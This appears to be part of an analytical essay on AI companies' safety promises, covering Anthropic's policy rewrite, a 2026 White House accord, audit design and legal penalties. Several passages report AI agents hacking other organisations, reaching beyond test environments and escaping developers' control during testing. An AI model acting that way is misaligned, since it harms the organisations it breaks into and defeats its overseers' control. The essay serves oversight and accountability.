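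Companies sometimes showed more restraint than their written rules required. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, AI systems crossed thresholds that companies judged too consequential for release without robust restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy had no separate threshold for cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic released a successor to the public with added safeguards.

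In mid-August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks after OpenAI described its pause, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training too. Both companies paused some training that summer, although only OpenAI still had a general promise to stop. Someone relying on the companies' written rules would have expected only OpenAI to pause, though two cases are too few to show that the promises made no difference.

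Anthropic's new policy relies more on public goals than on binding promises. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. When it set the goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of success, so meeting it was an achievement. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it would not have had to delay a model if it had missed the target.

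In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has a strong interest in people believing this, so each case needs its own evidence.

### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

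| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Weakened or voided a pause promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Not listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not listed |
| xAI | F | D | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not listed |
| Mistral | F | F | Not listed |

The four companies that weakened their promises also have the four highest grades, because a company can weaken a promise only if it has made one. The institute lists no published safety framework for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Judging companies only by whether they had gone back on a promise would rank Mistral above Anthropic and give companies a reason to promise nothing.

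Google DeepMind broadened its framework but weakened its promise to pause. An update added risks from manipulation, from misaligned models and from the company's internal use of its own models. In February 2025 the company had written that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It said, much as Anthropic later did, that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer uses them. The reviewers urged it to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments, and found it unclear who inside the company could stop a release without its top executives' agreement.

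Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, called for the company to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk. The index credits a later version with more detail on how Meta identifies risks and how they could lead to harm. But the index still counts Meta among the companies that weakened their promises. It recommends that Meta set measurable thresholds and set up a way to audit its framework.

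The grades are partly a matter of opinion, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute published only the averages, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute is an advocacy group, and Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The evidence is also uneven, because the reviewers had survey answers from only five of the companies. Mistral objected to the treatment of open models and told Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

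The finding about pause promises depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy and see that the general duty to hold back is gone. But evidence collection for the index ended two months before OpenAI announced its pause, so the index shows how companies changed their rules, but not what OpenAI and Anthropic did when their models became alarming that summer.

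### Changing a rule and breaking it

Anthropic has also reported small breaches of its own rules. In October 2024 it said that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Admitting them was honest, and few outsiders would have found out otherwise. In the same update, Anthropic doubled the interval between tests, so tests could now be twice as far apart without breaking the rules.

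Defenders of the 2026 rewrite can fairly say that changing a rule openly is better than breaking it secretly. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, and had never said the policy would not change. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy could do good without ironclad commitments, because lawmakers find it easier to require a safeguard that many companies already use. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that laws in California and New York now require companies to publish such documents.

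That is a good argument that the policy was useful, but it does not help people who relied on the promise to stop. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold it accountable. This is one person's memory, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. If trust involves commitment, as Katherine Hawley holds, people who believed such a promise can fairly feel let down even though Anthropic announced the change.

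Some disclosures were also easier to find than others. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, and it stated this plainly in the policy's changelog. In its website summary for the same date, it described "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Similarly, Zinner found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met its research threshold in November 2026, only the statement in the prospectus. The public would have had to read the documents closely to notice either.

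In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with modestly stronger safeguards and with getting its rivals to write frameworks. But he complains that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The timing of the 2025 changes supports the first complaint, though it does not prove that convenience was the motive.

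### Would a pause by one company achieve anything?

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. Amodei also considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

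The argument is somewhat convincing against a long pause, because a company that paused for two years would probably have little influence over what its rivals built. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made its promise in 2023. It says it had hoped that other companies and governments would act together once models reached dangerous thresholds, and that they mostly did not.

Short pauses set a company back less, and other companies may copy them. Amodei himself argues that when one company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers pushes others to follow. If he is right, a pause by one company could achieve more than Anthropic's policy suggests. Anthropic's pause became public soon after OpenAI's, but the same fears about rogue agents could explain both pauses.

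The argument also doesn't help the public tell companies apart, since a careful developer and a careless one that never meant to stop can both say that stopping alone would be pointless. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's head said he would support a pause. All three made this depend on other companies, in several countries, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and no company committed to going first.

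### What a promise is worth if its author can change it

A company can drop a voluntary promise at any time, so making one is weak evidence that the company will keep it. The public should learn much more from what it does when a model reaches the threshold at which the company promised to stop. If 60 of 100 companies are trustworthy but all 100 publish a rule to stop at the same threshold, the rule doesn't help the public tell which ones to trust.

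Suppose first that no company can change the rule before it reaches the threshold, and that 80% of the trustworthy companies and 30% of the others stop when they reach it. If 60 of 100 companies are trustworthy, 48 trustworthy companies and 12 others stop. Someone who sees a company stop should raise their estimate that it is trustworthy from 60% to 80%, and someone who sees it carry on should lower their estimate to 30%.

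Now suppose companies can drop the rule in advance, and that 60% of the trustworthy ones and 80% of the others do so. The trustworthy ones may sincerely believe that stopping alone is pointless. Of the 68 companies that drop the rule, 36 are trustworthy, so the public's estimate that any one of them is trustworthy should fall only from 60% to 53%. But the public loses the chance to see whether those companies would have followed the rule once doing so became expensive.

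Anthropic's rewrite was an early revision of this kind. It is only weak evidence that the company is less trustworthy than people thought, especially since Anthropic later paused some training though it had no general duty to. The bigger loss is that people could learn little about how well Anthropic keeps its word when it met its research threshold in November, because carrying on broke no promise.

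Companies have good reason to keep some freedom to revise their rules, because a rule written in 2023 may test for the wrong danger in 2026. They could keep that freedom and make their promises more informative by delaying any change that weakens a rule. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to wait a year before a weaker rule applied, it could not drop a safeguard just as a model was about to need it. But Anthropic could also abolish the waiting period, unless someone outside the company could hold it to the original terms.

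## Independent audits and the White House accord of 2026

An auditor can tell the public whether a company followed its safety rules, but cannot stop the company from rewriting them. How much people should conclude from the auditor's report depends on what the auditor checks, what the company lets the auditor see, who pays for the audit, and what the public gets to read.

### What an informative audit needs

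The audit has to apply a standard that a company could fail. For example, a rule could require an outside team to spend at least 200 hours attacking each new model's safeguards, and require the company to fix every severe flaw before release. An auditor could check the company's records and fixes to see whether it complied. A standard such as "the company tests its models adequately" is too vague, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether any company meets it.

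The auditor also needs evidence that the public lacks, because an auditor who reads only published documents can do little more than a careful journalist. At an AI company, that evidence includes unreleased models, full test results, logs of what the models did inside the company, and staff who can speak without their managers present.

Auditors who depend on their clients have a reason to be lenient, and companies that can choose their auditors have an incentive to seek lenient ones. Even if all auditors are honest, a pass is weaker evidence when companies can choose among them. In the earlier invented example, 80% of trustworthy firms and 20% of untrustworthy ones passed an audit. Suppose each firm can hire up to three auditors, who reach independent verdicts, and publish only a favourable report. Now 99% of the trustworthy firms and 49% of the untrustworthy ones can show a pass. The likelihood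 ratio falls from 4 to about 2, so a pass raises a 60% estimate that a firm is trustworthy to 75% instead of 86%.

Finally, the public has to see audit results that can differ between companies. If every audit ends with the same short statement that the company's controls are satisfactory, readers learn which companies were audited but not which did well.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to get a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's chimney gases and wastewater and reported the results to the state regulator, which could order a plant to close. An auditor who reported bad readings therefore risked losing the client.

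For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants instead of letting the plants choose, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers from a separate body then went back to the plants and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

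Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when 59% actually did. Even if every plant they reported really was over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants that passed. A pass should therefore have lowered the estimated chance that a plant was over the limit only slightly, from 59% to 56%.

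Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. That figure covers all the pollutants together, but if it held for particulates alone, only about 10 of every 51 plants that passed, or 20%, would have been over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where they did not depend on the client, so the arrangements mattered more than how honest individual auditors were.

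Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Duflo and colleagues measured this with a separate survey of plants in both groups, so the result does not depend on the auditors' reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. It also had advantages that an AI code lacks, because the law set numerical limits, the plants could not opt out, and a regulator received the reports. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on bad readings. Without such a regulator, truthful audits might inform people about companies without improving the companies' behavior.

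More checking does not always help either. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues reported another experiment with the same regulator. Doubling the rate of inspections at some plants made those plants comply only slightly more. Inspectors had to make the extra visits at random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than when they chose plants they suspected. An AI auditor limited to an agreed list of tests could have the same problem.

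### What the six companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which later government statements name instead. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use the accord's other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI.

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

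- **Internal controls** to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work as intended.
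- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Critics have objected to the word "should", but the final sentence is firmer: "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan lists the deadlines:

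| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

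These dates make the accord easier to check. By February, a journalist could ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one would have missed a deadline it had accepted. The Seoul pledge became informative in the same way when some signatories missed the date for publishing a framework. But hiring an auditor is easy for companies of this size, so if all six do it on time, people will know no more about which of them is careful.

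The timetable sets no deadline for auditors to finish any of their work. It also has the companies hire auditors a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help to spot gaps in the standards, but one that helps to write them will later be judging its own work.

### How the accord measures up

The accord and the timetable together do not fully meet any of the requirements for an informative audit.

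| Requirement | What the companies have agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that a company could fail | Each company will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Unmet so far |
| Access to non-public evidence | The auditor will assess whether controls work, but the text does not list what it may see | Unstated |
| An auditor who does not depend on the client | Each company hires an "independent" auditor, a word the text does not define | Unmet |
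| Published results that can differ | Auditors report to a committee of the board, and the text does not mention publication | Unstated |

The standard is the weakest part, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A company that aims to block 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and one that aims to block 60% would both pass if they hit their targets. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

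The promise to stop models hacking into systems comes closest to a standard that a company could fail, because an auditor can count break-ins. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had already described four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that two other signatories, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments. But the public cannot use these disclosures to rank the six companies, because a company that reported nothing may not have looked. An auditor who searched all six companies' logs in the same way could compare them fairly, without making companies look worse for having disclosed incidents.

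An auditor would need extensive access to do that. Trump was doubtful about outsiders examining models at all, and according to Duball, he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That complexity is a reason to give an auditor more time and expert staff. The accord already commits each company to letting an auditor in.

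The accord also treats confidence as the result that audits should produce. According to its text, the four layers will give companies, customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. But a demanding audit would sometimes reduce confidence. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring missed half of its models' attempts to reach the internet, the public should have less confidence in that company. Under the accord, the board would learn of such a finding, but the public might not.

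### What professional auditors object to

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from firms that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord encouraging but objects that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. TRUSTe's privacy seal misled shoppers in a similar way.

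Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible audit market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not. If clients and the public cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, the superficial one wins on price. Auditors would then face the same problem that audits are meant to solve among AI companies.

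Both critics would benefit from the rules they ask for. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that provides accredited AI assurance, and she suggests accreditation as one way to verify an assessor's competence. Strict entry requirements could shut out small non-profit evaluators, some of which know more about dangerous capabilities than a general audit firm. Desai partly addresses this by writing that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

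Her criticism of the accord is sound regardless of who makes it, because anyone can read the text and see that the definitions are missing. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. She wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of quality, and these would probably help. But the company would still choose and pay its assessor, and disclosing that conflict of interest would not remove it. Gujarat's auditors worked under the same arrangement and passed plants that broke the law.

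### Proposals for a standards body

A central body could take the choice of auditor away from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a body modeled on FINRA, which oversees US brokers. It would at least accredit auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also proposed a standards body of this kind.

In 2026, AI companies took a related idea to the G7, the group of large democratic economies. They asked governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The commentary recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help set the standards and the resulting standards are enforceable.

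FINRA is a more demanding model than the term "self-regulation" suggests. US firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and it publishes each broker's record of complaints and penalties on a free website, BrokerCheck.

That website matters most for calibrated trust. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used its records and found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so a client who looks up an adviser gets strong evidence about whom to avoid. Yet 44% of advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct found another in the industry within a year, which means that many clients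 and employers either did not check the records or were not deterred by them.

A standards body for AI could copy the useful features of FINRA and the Gujarat experiment. The companies would pay into a common fund, and the body would assign auditors, pay them a fixed fee and have a second team repeat a random share of their tests. Repeating tests should be easier than in Gujarat, where the smoke had blown away by the time the second team arrived, because an AI company can keep the exact version of a model that the auditor examined.

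Random assignment would protect auditors less than it did in Gujarat. Six companies need only a few auditors, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at one of these companies or hope to. The companies would also fund the body, so an auditor who no longer depends on one client might still depend on all of them together. Such an auditor would have little reason to favour one signatory over another, so the rankings might be fair, but there would be a risk of the standard being low enough for every company to pass.

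### Current work on auditing AI developers

Brundage and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a leading AI developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. This is broader than the audit in the accord, which checks whether the company's controls work as the company intended. A frontier AI auditor would also assess whether those controls are good enough.

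The paper defines four assurance levels to show how much an audit establishes. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The accord does not specify which level of audit its signatories should get. A company could honestly announce an "independent audit" at the lowest level, and most people would not know that the other levels existed.

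Commercial audits of AI products are developing faster. Desai describes a joint scheme from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI products. The scheme combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Repeated tests suit AI better than a yearly certificate because a company may replace its main model several times a year. But a business buying a customer-service agent and a public worried about an unreleased model need different information, and a certificate for the agent would not cover the model.

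METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is closer to what the public needs, because it showed readers where an outsider with private evidence disagreed with the company. Readers could not use it to compare Anthropic with the other five signatories, because METR did not publish similar reviews of them.

### A result that would tell the signatories apart

For the public to tell one signatory from another, auditors would have to apply the same tests to all six companies over the same period and publish the results by name. An invented report on three companies might look like this:

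| | Company P | Company Q | Company R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a team, an auditor and a board committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety controls tested | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Controls that failed | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Failures not fixed after 60 days | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Requests for evidence that the company refused | 0 | 1 | 25 |

Under the accord's timetable, all three companies look the same, because each has met the requirement in the first row. The other rows give people reason to trust P more than Q. R has the fewest failures, but it refused most of what the auditor requested, so having only one failure is little evidence that it is safe. Publishing refusals would stop a company from improving its result by hiding evidence.

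Such a report could state how many controls failed and how serious the failures were without giving away secrets. Only the company would receive the details of any flaw that an attacker could use. The public would have to take the auditor's word for those details, which is another reason to have a second team repeat some of the tests.

The report should also give more detail than a pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue for pass marks because mediocre firms might not apply if everyone could see their exact scores. That risk matters less here because all the leading companies have already agreed to an audit.

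Researchers would still have to test whether the scores predicted incidents. They could check whether companies with more failed controls went on to have more of them. Where possible, they could use reports from victims and other outsiders, as Edelman used SiteAdvisor's tests to judge website seals. With only six companies, this would take years, and one bad incident could dominate the result. The public could see sooner whether the companies had fixed the faults that the auditors found.

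Nothing in the accord prevents the companies from agreeing to publish a report like this now. But the careless ones would have the most to lose, and a company that expected to rank last could refuse to take part or leave the accord before the auditors finished.

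## What legal penalties add to a voluntary promise

A company that leaves the White House accord breaks no law. Legislators can make such promises expensive to break without writing the promises themselves. They can let each company write its own safety rules, then fine it for ignoring them. They can also make signing a code optional but fine companies that breach the legal duties behind it. Older consumer law can also punish a company for false claims about its safety, even if it made those claims voluntarily.

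A fine falls only on companies that break their promises, so a careless company should expect to pay more than a careful one. Spence's model requires this difference for a signal to be informative, but the fine must also be large enough to deter careless companies from promising. Suppose a company gains $10 million in sales by promising to have outsiders test every model. A careful company has a 5% chance of breaking the promise, a careless one has a 60% chance, and the authorities catch one breach in three. The careless company should then expect to pay a fifth of the fine, so a fine above $50 million will stop it from making the promise. The careful company should expect to pay a sixtieth, so it will make the promise unless the fine is above $600 million. If the fine is only $1 million, the careless company expects to pay $200,000 and still makes the promise.

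Actual fines vary widely:

| Law | What the company still chooses | Maximum fine | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | What its safety framework says | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | What its safety framework says | $1 million per violation, perhaps more for repeat violations | Department of Financial Services |
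| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Whether to sign the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | What it claims in public | $2,500 per violation | State Attorney General |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | What it claims in public | Usually none for a first deception, but fines for breaking a later order | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

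Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, or about $1 million every two hours. By comparison, 3% of the year's revenue would be $138 million.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short explanation.

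The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that an AI commits on its own, or loss of control. The law sets which subjects companies must cover but lets them decide how strict to be.

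A company violates SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the law prohibits, or doesn't follow its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about the company's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally, so the state's Office of Emergency Services now receives confidential summaries instead. The public therefore learns least about experimental models, such as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. A month after the attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen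 SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework just before a rule would apply, but it has to publish the change and give a reason. Anthropic did both voluntarily when it dropped its general promise to pause.

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with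 latest model releases*.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to the safety findings it publishes. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated. In its reply, OpenAI did not explain the missing tiers. If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI could have to pay at most $3 million. Only the Attorney General can seek that penalty, so the Midas Project could publicise the alleged breach but not sue over it under SB 53.

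New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Polk, a law firm, writes that large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, much as they must in California.

New York differs more in how it will enforce the law. Its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rulemaking power could matter more than the fine, because the department might be able to specify what a framework must contain if companies submit vague ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million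 per violation, while Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists penalties among New York's additions to the Californian model. When Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025, her office described fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which may explain the difference between the two accounts.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, report on the risks of each model, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

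The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and has to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and should expect more requests for information. In 2025 OpenAI urged California to go further and treat developers that had signed the European code as complying with the state's own rules. That would have given companies credit for signing before anyone had checked whether they kept their commitments.

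By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model, evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its developer. The first companies to face serious questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole code. In October the AI Office was looking into them after their agents hacked other companies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still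 assessing their replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents were running in tests. Signatories of the code, however, promise to manage a model's risks throughout its life, including before release. If the act does not cover testing before release, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more than the Commission can enforce, and that part of the code depends on goodwill, as the White House accord does.

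### What a refusal revealed

Meta refused to sign the European code, and xAI accepted only one chapter of it. A year later, both companies signed the White House accord, which carries no penalties. This is some evidence that legal backing changes who signs. The European code's list of signatories distinguishes Anthropic from Meta, while the accord's does not.

It is less clear whether that difference tracked trustworthiness. The three companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index were all covered by full signatures, and Meta and xAI got lower grades. But Mistral also signed the whole code, and it failed the index and missed the Seoul deadline, which Meta had met. As a French company, Mistral may have had more reason than Meta to stay on good terms with European regulators.

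xAI accepted the safety chapter, so its partial refusal is stronger evidence about its approach to copyright and disclosure than about how it handles dangerous models. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and may have judged that signing would give the Commission more to hold against it. A cautious reader in 2025 could reasonably have trusted Meta a little less for refusing, but should have given more weight to its safety framework.

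### Punishing false claims

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and many US states have similar laws. Under the FTC's usual test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Some promises are easier to challenge under this test than others. If a company says that an outside auditor checks its safety controls and it has no auditor, the statement is false. A company claims much less if it signs the accord's statement that each developer "should" have an auditor. A sincere promise that the company later breaks falls in between. It becomes easier to challenge if the company still claims to be keeping it, as TRUSTe did about its yearly reviews of websites.

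In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an ABC News report that the inquiry covered allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. By mid-October the FTC had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC had not said which statements or conduct it was examining, so it is too early to count this as enforcement of a safety pledge. Duball noted that after the accord's signing, President Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the FTC.

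California went further on 16 November 2026, when its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

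In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Incidents at other companies may justify suing them too, but they do not show that OpenAI's assurances were true. The state has not proved its allegations either.

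The investigation has already produced information that no voluntary code did. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint says that OpenAI gave investigators little else except public information and redacted messages. A subpoena can therefore do part of an auditor's work, though slowly and only after something has gone wrong. It also reveals mostly information about the company under investigation, so the public still cannot compare OpenAI with rivals whose records nobody has demanded.

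California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, along with repayment of money, surrender of profits and court orders to change how the company works. The total fine could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the statutory limit for each one. If the court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, it could fine each entity $250 million. A court order could cost OpenAI even more if it delayed the company's research.

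Other lawsuits are about products. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from the chatbot. OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. These cases could make companies more careful about what they say to customers, but they do not test whether a company ran the safety checks it promised a government.

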